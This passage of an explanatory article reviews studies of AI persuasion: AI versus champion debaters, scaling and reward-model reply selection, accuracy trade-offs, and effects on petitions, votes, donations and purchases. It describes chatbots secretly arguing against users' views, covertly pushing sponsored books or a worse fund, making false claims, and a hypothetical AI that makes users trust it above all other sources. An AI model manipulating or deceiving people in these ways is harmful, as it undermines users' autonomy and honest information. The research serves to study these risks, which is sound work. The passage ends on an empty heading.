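The prediction that one conversation will change an opinion or an action requires the fewest theoretical assumptions. It requires that the person pay attention for a few minutes and that facts or arguments can change the belief in question. It could be true even if there are firm limits on how far other beliefs can be changed. For the AI to be "super" persuasive, there must also be plenty of room to improve on the best human persuader, so the argument from evolution is relevant. Poor training signals are only a modest obstacle because developers can measure opinions and purchases.

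The lasting grip depends on the most demanding assumptions. One exposure would have to overcome the listener's wariness, and the new belief would have to survive after the chat ended and friends began to object. To affect "many people", it would also have to work on those who aren't unusually vulnerable. Barnes describes a test fairly close to this scenario. Someone who knows that an AI may lie and fake videos talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about a 50% chance that they come away trusting it above all other sources for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but called such estimates "very made-up numbers".

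Even that AI would persuade its listener for only a few days. But as Barnes points out, it would only have to make the listener trust it enough to come back before the effect wore off. Influence that depended on return visits could be as strong as Musk feared, though "one-shot" would be a loose description of it.

The prediction that people will hand over their judgement hardly depends on super-persuasion. Barnes imagines an assistant that is reliably right about things its user can check, so the user starts to trust it about things they can't, and lets it decide which news they see. Barnes put the chance of this at 30%, twice that of the more powerful persuader. The wariness Mercier describes would do little to prevent it, because trusting a source with a good record is part of how open vigilance works. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* would call this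 a temptation to defer to a competent AI rather than persuasion.

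## Can one conversation with today's AI change someone's mind?

Yes, a conversation with today's AI can change someone's mind, though usually by a modest amount, and most of the change fades. In experiments first published in June 2026, a single typed conversation of about 15 minutes moved people's views on a policy by about 13 points out of 100, more than champion debaters did. Ten months later, about 2 of those points remained.

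Two studies from 2025 had already set older models against ordinary people, and both help to make sense of the later result.

### GPT-4 in a debate and Claude in a quiz

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They assigned each person a side at random, and an opponent that was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received personal details about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

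GPT-4 did best when it had the personal details. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were then 81% higher than in debates between two people without such details. Odds of 1.81 to 1 correspond to a probability of:

1.81 ÷ (1 + 1.81) = 64%

Excluding ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater about 64% of the time. That figure is not the share of people it won over. The average difference between the two kinds of debate was only about a third of a point on the five-point scale.

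Without personal details, GPT-4's lead over humans was small enough to be due to chance. The paper originally reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with those details and GPT-4 without them. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal details beat people, but it can't show that the details were the reason.

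GPT-4 also had a handicap that looks important in hindsight. The researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more.

Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. The 888 participants each answered ten two-option questions and could earn money for correct answers. Most had a chat partner, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person with a cash incentive to persuade them. For each question, the researchers secretly told the partner to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

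Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. These figures include answers people would have given anyway, so it is more revealing to compare quiz takers' accuracy with the 70% scored by people working alone. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders moved accuracy less, to 78% and 62%.

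Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point with each further question. This is the growing wariness that Clark described, and the researchers found a likely reason. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, so they had probably noticed that it was unreliable. Afterwards they went along with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Noticing the same thing about a human persuader made almost no difference.

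People penalised a misleading AI, which is encouraging, but they could do so because the questions had right answers, some of which they already knew. Someone arguing with a chatbot about housing policy will seldom have such an easy way to test its honesty.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

An AI can beat ordinary internet users at persuasion without being "super persuasive". *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against opponents with a better chance of winning. The researchers, some from the UK government's AI Security Institute, revised the paper in November and renamed it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

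The researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants whose opinions the persuaders tried to change. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to adjust a test afterwards to get a striking result.

In the first three experiments, persuadees rated one of ten stances on UK policy before and after a typed conversation of about 14 minutes. Their partner was a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, ChatGPT-4o discussing a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was human.

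The AI persuaders were two Claude Opus models, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. According to Clark, the Claude models were the most persuasive. All six models had instructions to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025).

The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was 132 random workers from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. The second was 87 of the best performers in a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy stances to use, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The fourth was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm,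 who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour for the experiment.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's effect in this comparison was just under 13 points, nearly three times that of a random person but only about one and a half times that of an elite debater. The professional canvassers did no better than the amateurs who had come through the tournament.

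Group averages could hide a few unusually persuasive individuals, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best human's effect was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. A randomly selected layperson typically had only about eight conversations, so luck could make almost anyone look unusually persuasive. To allow for this, the researchers pulled each person's estimate towards the group average, which also makes it harder for anyone to stand out. But the conclusion held without that adjustment, when only 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's. If the humans had been just as persuasive as AI, luck alone would have produced about 16.

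In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on information, and AI still outperformed them by 6.0 points. Relying on facts therefore doesn't explain why the humans lost to AI.

### One man's score and a hundred opponents

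Suppose a man rates his support for a policy at 40 out of 100, so he is mildly against it. If he moves by the average amount, he will be at about 53 after talking to an AI, which puts him mildly in favor, but at about 47 after talking to a human persuader, which leaves him still slightly against.

For this reason, counting the people who changed sides makes the effect look more dramatic. Of every 100 people who began opposed to a stance, 48 supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

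Some of the 48 would have crossed the line by chance. Many others may have moved only a short way, like the man in the example. After a conversation with one of the most persuasive systems available, 52 of the 100 still did not support the stance, so that system is far from irresistible. But an extra 14 converts per 100 opponents would be enough to decide many referendums if the effect held up in the real world and lasted until polling day.

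AI's lead over humans was larger among people who started out sceptical. It was roughly 9 points for those at the lower quartile of initial agreement and roughly 4 for those at the upper quartile. This is probably partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues next tried to close the gap from both sides. They invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written instead.

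After coaching, the debaters wrote messages about a fifth longer and made about half again as many fact-checkable claims per conversation, up from roughly three to between four and five. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. AI's lead over them was 6.0 points before coaching, measured within the first experiment alone, and 4.1 points afterwards.

Slowing down the AI worked better. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. In one condition, the researchers made the AI wait about a minute and a half before replying and kept its messages to an average of 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

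Because the comparison was randomised, it is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how quickly. It also counts against the idea that these models had found a hidden psychological trick, since they should have been able to use one in 55 words.

### Persuasion by the number of claims

The researchers think speed and length matter because they let the AI make more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The pattern also held among the human groups alone. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so padding would probably have been less persuasive than adding claims.

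The persuadees' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Slowing down the AI lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned by almost 12 points each. Ratings of how well people felt understood fell by about 7 points, although the slower AI seemed more human.

But the researchers did not vary the number of claims independently of everything else, and a correlation across 13 averages can't prove that the claims were what persuaded people. The slowed-down AI still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only tied with them, which suggests that other factors mattered too. The humans may have been slightly more persuasive per claim.

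It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader. People might also take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong, without considering the claims themselves. The first two would be fairly reasonable ways to change one's mind, but the third would not.

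Schoenegger and colleagues had suggested that AI is more persuasive than people because it expresses more conviction. That did not explain the result here. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, and its lead remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People whose partner had made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say the partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship). False claims were also just as likely as true ones to leave people feeling they had learned a lot.

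This is hard to reconcile with Mercier's view that people keep their beliefs when they can neither check a claim nor trust its source. The people being persuaded changed their views even though they did not know their conversation partner and could hardly have checked 37 claims in 14 minutes.

Kobi Hackenburg, the study's lead author, says in an interview for Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* that AI persuades by packing in information, not by psychological manipulation. That fairly describes the technique, since nobody had told the models to exploit loneliness or fear. But deceiving someone is also a way of manipulating them, and one false statistic among 37 can still do harm. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections. Accuracy depended heavily on the model, with some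 more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

### Real money for Save the Children

People can change a questionnaire answer without giving up any money, so in the fourth experiment the researchers gave each person being persuaded a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what an individual donation can achieve.

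Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, both compared with a conversation about an unrelated subject. This 14.7 pence difference is larger than the 10.8 pence reported in the paper's first version, which Clark and others covered in June.

The AI raised more than canvassers did mainly by getting willing people to give more. Out of every 100 people they tried to persuade, only about 6 more gave something after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser. Among those who gave anything, the average gift was about 13 pence higher after talking to the AI.

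This meets one of the tests for the prediction that a conversation can change an action as well as an opinion. But the action required very little sacrifice. People had only just received the money as a bonus, few would object to the cause, and they could donate without leaving the page. Persuading someone to give away 21 pence more of a bonus is little evidence of whether an AI could persuade them to empty a savings account.

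### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the persuadees again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policy stances, typically about ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 points, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

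The man who began at 40 and rose to 53 would therefore be back at about 42, and would probably have returned to his original side if he had switched.

The donation effect did not last either. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers gave people another £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. They could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation, whether with the AI or a canvasser.

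Because a small change in attitudes remained ten months later, at least some of the original change was probably real. People sometimes tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, but few would remember to keep doing it for that long. The AI's effect also did not fade faster than the human persuaders' effect. About a seventh of the AI's initial effect remained, compared with about a twentieth of the humans'. One might have expected the opposite if the AI had merely overwhelmed people with facts, since opinions that people form without much thought tend to be less stable.

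These results are mildly reassuring about the prediction that a single exposure leaves someone with a lasting, powerful belief. Most people drifted back to their old opinion without anyone arguing them out of the new one. But an average effect of 1.9 points could include a few people who changed permanently, and nobody in these experiments spoke to the AI about the policy every day. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Barnes's persuader would depend on their doing so, because it only has to make its listener come back before the effect wears off.

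### Typing to strangers

The persuadees were volunteers who earned about £12 an hour, and many took part in several sessions. They had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour reading what someone wrote to them about policy, which is more attention than most political messages get. AI's lead held up in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so it doesn't seem to depend on one kind of participant. But people who would never sign up for such a conversation might react differently or leave it early. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) argues that AI's advantage over professionals probably does not yet extend outside the lab.

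The persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to convince. An AI that is more persuasive than an unknown debater might not be more persuasive than a doctor discussing vaccination with a patient she has known for ten years. The comparison also left out experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians.

Restricting the contest to text may have mattered even more. If the AI's advantage came from producing words quickly, typing was close to the worst format for its opponents. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and did not let human persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A debater who took 95 seconds to type 54 words could have spoken about 240 in that time at an ordinary 150 words a minute, not far short of the AI's 294. A talking AI would have to slow to a speed people can follow. A spoken contest might therefore end more like the one in which the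 slowed-down AI only tied, though rapport and tone of voice could push the result either way.

The ten stances were all about public policy, where many people have mild opinions and little to lose by changing them. The conversations did not test whether someone could be persuaded to leave a religion or a marriage. The last of the original conversations took place in May 2026, so models released since then have not been tested against the debaters.

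## What makes an AI persuasive, and does the effect keep growing?

An AI's persuasiveness seems to depend more on how its developers train it to behave and what they instruct it to do than on its size or what it knows about the person it is talking to. Bigger models have been more persuasive on average, but each equal gain has taken about ten times as much computing power as the one before.

Most of the evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study that was also the source of the fact-based instructions AI later used against champion debaters. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with 19 language models, and in each conversation the model argued for one of 707 political stances. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the personal information it received, so they could estimate how much each contributed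 to persuasion.

| Change | Added persuasive effect, in points | Effect without the change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Picking the best of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Picking the best of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Giving the AI personal information | 0.4 | 8.5 |

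### Size helps, but slowly

An earlier experiment had suggested that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, studied short written messages instead of conversations. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues, then tested the messages on Americans in spring 2024. A model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, was about as persuasive as the leading models of the time, which were probably at least 40 times as large.

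The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), suggests that larger models were more persuasive because they were better at writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for their assigned side. Once the researchers adjusted for these skills, size no longer made a clear difference. The leading models already had full marks on them, which left little room for improvement. The researchers estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for a single message, though they noted that training a model specifically to persuade might raise it.

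In the 2025 study, talking to GPT-4o was about 3 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Around two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later, compared with the seventh that remained after ten months in the 2026 experiments.

Larger models were still generally more persuasive in conversation. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved people by only 1.2 points, while the best moved them by 11.8. Across all models, the effect rose by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing, the total arithmetic used to train a model on text. But among commercial models alone, the estimated rise was only 0.3 points, and the true figure could easily be zero.

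xAI's Grok-3 shows how weak that relationship had become. It had used more computing than any other model in the study, about 12 times as much as GPT-4o by outside estimates. Yet its effect was 9.1 points, while a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 reached 11.8.

The figure for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o was only 8.6. The two versions were probably the same size, so the difference must have come mainly from post-training, which follows a model's initial learning from text and shapes how it behaves. Across all the conditions the researchers tested, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. Based on the curve for size, a hundredfold increase in computing would add slightly less, 3.2 points. OpenAI's methods are not public, so outsiders can't tell which change made the difference or whether anyone intended it.

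### How a reward model picks a reply

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They built a reward model, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. They trained it, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved, and it learned to predict that movement from the conversation so far.

For the shopkeeper who fears losing customers while the tram line is under construction, the persuading model drafts 12 replies. One gives figures for shops near other tram lines, another explains how to claim compensation, and a third talks about cleaner air. The reward model predicts how far each reply would shift her opinion, and the system sends her the one with the highest score. The process repeats each time she answers. In the last of the three experiments, the system chose from 20 drafts each time.

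This does not train the persuading model. The model is like a speechwriter who gives a pile of drafts to an editor who has watched tens of thousands of audiences.

For open models, which anyone can download and modify, the editor added 2.3 points. The effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, slightly above that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone who wanted a persuasive AI would therefore not need one of the largest models or have to get past big companies' safeguards.

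Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, and Grok-3 went from 9.1 to 9.7. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much. The reward model also chose only among replies written under the same instructions, so choosing from a wider range might have worked better.

Training open models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations was less successful. The gain was 0.3 points, which could have been chance. One possible reason is that some of those conversations went well because the person was easy to persuade, and copying the AI's words would not help with somebody more stubborn.

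A newer experiment had more success with training on examples. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that researchers took a model they had trained on conspiracy material and trained it further on persuasive examples, which increased the average change in attitude by 73%, from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's own scale. This shows that examples can help a model persuade, but not that the model became exceptionally persuasive. Participants were most resistant on subjects such as the effects of social media, where daily experience had already given them firm opinions.

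### Facts, stories and personal details

Each model in the 2025 study also received one of eight sets of instructions. The simplest told it to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out their views before arguing, a technique that political campaigners call deep canvassing.

Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Storytelling made no difference, while moral appeals and deep canvassing did slightly worse than the simplest instructions. These techniques may still work when people use them, since a story about a sick relative might be more moving from a neighbour than from a chatbot.

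Personal information made surprisingly little difference. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. In later experiments they added details such as age, education and party, and trained reward models to use them. Personalization added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1.

Research since then has been mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals that the researchers had tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so an AI that misjudges someone may be less persuasive than one that doesn't personalise at all. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or personality affected how much people trusted it but didn't consistently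 change their donations.

The 0.4-point figure is good evidence about what a chatbot can do with a short profile of a stranger, but weak evidence about what it could do with a year of somebody's conversations. A profile with a person's age, party and opinion on trams doesn't include the argument she had with her sister or the kind of reassurance that usually calms her down. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalisation over time, points out that chatbots can now draw on memories of earlier sessions and data from other apps. It compares personalisation based on memory with personalisation based on a survey, which is closer to the situation that worries people.

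### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the changes that made AI more persuasive often made it less truthful. They used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The most persuasive models were less accurate when instructed to use facts. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under those instructions, compared with 78% under others. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model also made open models slightly less accurate, while training them to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate but not more persuasive. Grok-3 was about as accurate as much smaller models.

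The evidence suggests that the models did not win people over by lying. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, its claims became a little less accurate, but it did not become more persuasive. Across the whole study, false claims added no persuasive effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models probably ran short of accurate facts as they tried to supply more, and made false claims instead.

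The researchers then estimated the effect of using the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal information. It was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. Someone who wanted only to persuade would have little reason to fix this, because the inaccuracies did not make the conversations less persuasive.

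### Do newer models change the picture?

The leading models of early 2025 had an average effect of 10.6 points, and newer models reached about 13 in the 2026 contest with human experts. The experiments were similar, but they used different issues and control conversations, and the 2026 models all had the fact-based instructions. Those differences could explain much of the increase. The best combination from 2025 had also done better than the 2026 average, so these results show no sign that persuasive power is growing rapidly.

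The advice to use facts now looks less reliable. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 with 19,145 people on two US issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. It mainly measured how many people supported the chatbot's side afterwards, so its figures can't be compared with shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

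In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for its side by 19 percentage points, GPT-5 by 16, Gemini 3 by 15 and Grok 4 by 12. Grok 4 was also the weakest overall in the first experiment, although it outperformed a human campaign video on immigration. That video lasted a minute at most, so people gave the chatbots far more attention.

Instructions to use facts did not make the models more persuasive overall. They seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but they cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. With the simplest instructions, GPT-5 stood out for suggesting actions, such as signing a petition. Chen and colleagues found that such suggestions were associated with larger changes of opinion, while prominent sources and numbers were not.

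This doesn't prove that a call to action persuades anyone, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind. A rating of how prominently the AI used evidence is also different from the number of claims it made, which predicted persuasion so well in the contest with human experts. But the result suggests that the best technique varies between models. It may also depend on the goal. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites earlier evidence that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to take political action.

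### What would an effect of 50 points take?

An effect of 50 points would move someone from 40 out of 100, mildly against a policy, to 90, strongly in favour, which is a reasonable stand-in for one-shotting their opinion. The average effect could be that large only if people started at 50 or below, because the scale stops at 100. The two calculations below are illustrations rather than forecasts, because they extend the measured trends far beyond the data.

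The first uses computing. Starting from 10.6 points and adding 1.59 for each tenfold increase gives:

(50 − 10.6) ÷ 1.59 ≈ 25 tenfold increases

A developer would need several trillion trillion times as much computing as the leading models of early 2025 used. Reaching that would take about 50 years if the largest training runs grew tenfold every two years without interruption. Even the steepest slope that fits the data would require more than 18 tenfold increases.

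The second uses claims. In the contest with human experts, slowing down the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, roughly a third, and cost it about 4 points. Suppose that each tripling of claims adds 4 points. The unrestricted AI had an effect of 13.9 points in those experiments, so it would need:

(50 − 13.9) ÷ 4 ≈ 9 triplings

37 × 3⁹ ≈ 730,000 claims

At the pace of the experiment, 37 claims in 14 minutes, this conversation would last more than six months without a break for sleep.

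The answer depends heavily on whether each extra claim keeps adding the same amount. The 2025 study estimated that each one was associated with another 0.3 points. If that rate held, the AI would need only about 160 claims, which would take an hour. But a constant rate already fits badly within the range that researchers have tested. At that rate, going from 37 claims to 12 should have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, almost twice the actual drop. Extra claims therefore seem to add less and less, though slowing down the AI changed other things besides the number of claims.

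### Why the curves can't rule out a one-shot

If these trends are even roughly right, an AI that could one-shot people would need a different mechanism from the ones in these experiments, perhaps trust built up over months, emotional attachment, or some technique nobody has tested. Giving people more facts or making the same kind of model bigger would not be enough.

The curves can't rule out such a mechanism. A chart of sailing ships' speeds against sail size could not have been used to predict the steam engine. The jump between the two versions of GPT-4o already shows that a change in training can produce a gain that model size does not predict.

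No one in these studies has trained an AI to persuade with anything like the effort companies put into training AI to write code. The reward model could only choose from replies that another model would have written anyway. It was also trained on only about one five-hundredth as many conversations as the 30 million in Beth Barnes's calculation.

These experiments could also miss rare but extreme effects. If a new technique moved one person in a thousand by an extra 50 points and did nothing to anyone else, it would affect a thousand people in a city of a million but raise the average by only 0.05 points, far too little for the experiments to detect.

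## Do these effects carry over from experiments to ordinary life?

Present evidence suggests that these effects carry over only partly. In experiments, AI can change people's answers on a questionnaire and also get them to sign petitions and pick products, but in nearly all of these experiments researchers paid people to give it their attention. When people simply used a chatbot for eight weeks, its secret attempts to change their political views had almost no effect.

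### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

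Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, that equals 1 extra person in every 100 taking the AI's side after the secret persuasion, and 21 after the open conversation. The last two figures are numbers of people, so they aren't directly comparable to the 13-point shift in the contest with champion debaters.

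The most likely reason for the gap is that the secretly persuasive chatbot rarely had a chance to argue its side. Suppose the policy was a higher minimum wage, and a man who opposed it spent the eight weeks asking for recipes and help with a spreadsheet. The chatbot could argue with him only when he mentioned wages, perhaps once. The open conversation, by contrast, was about the policy from start to finish. If the subject came up for only one user in twenty, and those users became 20 points more likely to take the AI's side, the average effect of the secret persuasion would be only 1 point.

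Timing probably widened the gap too. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than that of a remark the chatbot made in the second week. In other research, most of AI's effect on policy opinions had faded after ten months.

Secrecy alone doesn't explain the result. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also told their AI to hide its purpose, and it still persuaded many people to sign petitions in conversations of about seven minutes. The difference is that those conversations were about the petition. Being subtle enough that nobody notices makes an AI less persuasive, as the book-buying experiment below shows. Being open about the aim may do little to reduce persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that argue against conspiracy theories, found no detectable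 loss of effect when people knew what the AI was trying to do.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. This is convincing for the situation they tested, in which a company secretly biases a general-purpose assistant. It is less convincing for people who bring up politics themselves, as some do when they call Grok into public threads on X. The result is also weak evidence against Beth Barnes's idea that an AI could build influence through return visits. Users had eight weeks to get used to the chatbot, yet its asides on the policy barely moved them. A chatbot designed to win their affection might have had more effect.

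### Petitions and votes

In the petition experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI about a real campaign, such as one for proportional representation or one against the use of facial recognition. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. In the first experiment, people also gave the campaign's organisation 8 pence more of a bonus they had just received than those who had the neutral chat.

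Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. Telling the AI to use facts about the issue was among the best methods for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The study compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and 8 in the other, too few to rule out a moderate relationship between the two effects.

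The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who did not already support a petition, but most of the signatures it gained came from existing supporters. If a woman who has always disliked factory farming signs a petition about pigs because a chatbot asked her to, she is acting on a view she already held. Getting supporters to act matters for campaigns, which often win through turnout, but it is weak evidence for Musk's prediction because the chatbot did not have to change her mind.

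Voting is a more important choice, and here AI had smaller effects on people who disagreed with it. In a December 2025 *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, people talked with an AI that favoured a leading candidate in a national election. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. An AI arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects were larger among the study's 1,530 Canadian and 2,118 Polish participants.

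Most Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, which may be why six minutes of new information made less difference than it does on an obscure policy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the shift remained when the researchers contacted participants weeks later. The researchers measured candidate preference, not votes cast, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

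### Books, funds and household budgets

The experiments may come closest to ordinary life in shopping, because people already ask chatbots what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who often read e-books choose a Kindle title to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

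| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference. When the chatbot hid its persuasion, its advantage over the search engine fell by about half, but only about 15% of shoppers said they had noticed any bias. Even when the chatbot made no effort to hide its persuasion, only 22% did.

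The researchers then offered each person a dollar in place of the book. People whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of real conviction. That interpretation seems generous, since more than 60% of people in every group took the dollar. The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer a choice between unfamiliar books that most people valued at less than a dollar, but not that it could persuade them to buy something expensive, such as a car.

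Higher financial stakes might not protect people from AI persuasion. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one promoting the worse fund lowered it by almost 30, even though participants could have spotted the bad advice by comparing the funds carefully. The chatbot's influence was no weaker when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive were less persuasive than the chatbot. However, the funds were virtual, and people would have a stronger reason to check the advice if they could lose their savings.

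There is also some evidence about real household budgets. In July 2026, Gorodnichenko and Heil (*What Would Jeeves Do?*, 2026) gave some of about 4,000 Americans up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and what it meant for their spending. Most asked about their own budgets, and the assistant usually advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of inflation largely unchanged. Acting on the advice without learning much about inflation slightly resembles the prediction that people will hand over their judgement, though taking sensible budget advice is far from giving up the ability to decide.

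### From 49 to 99, then down to 10

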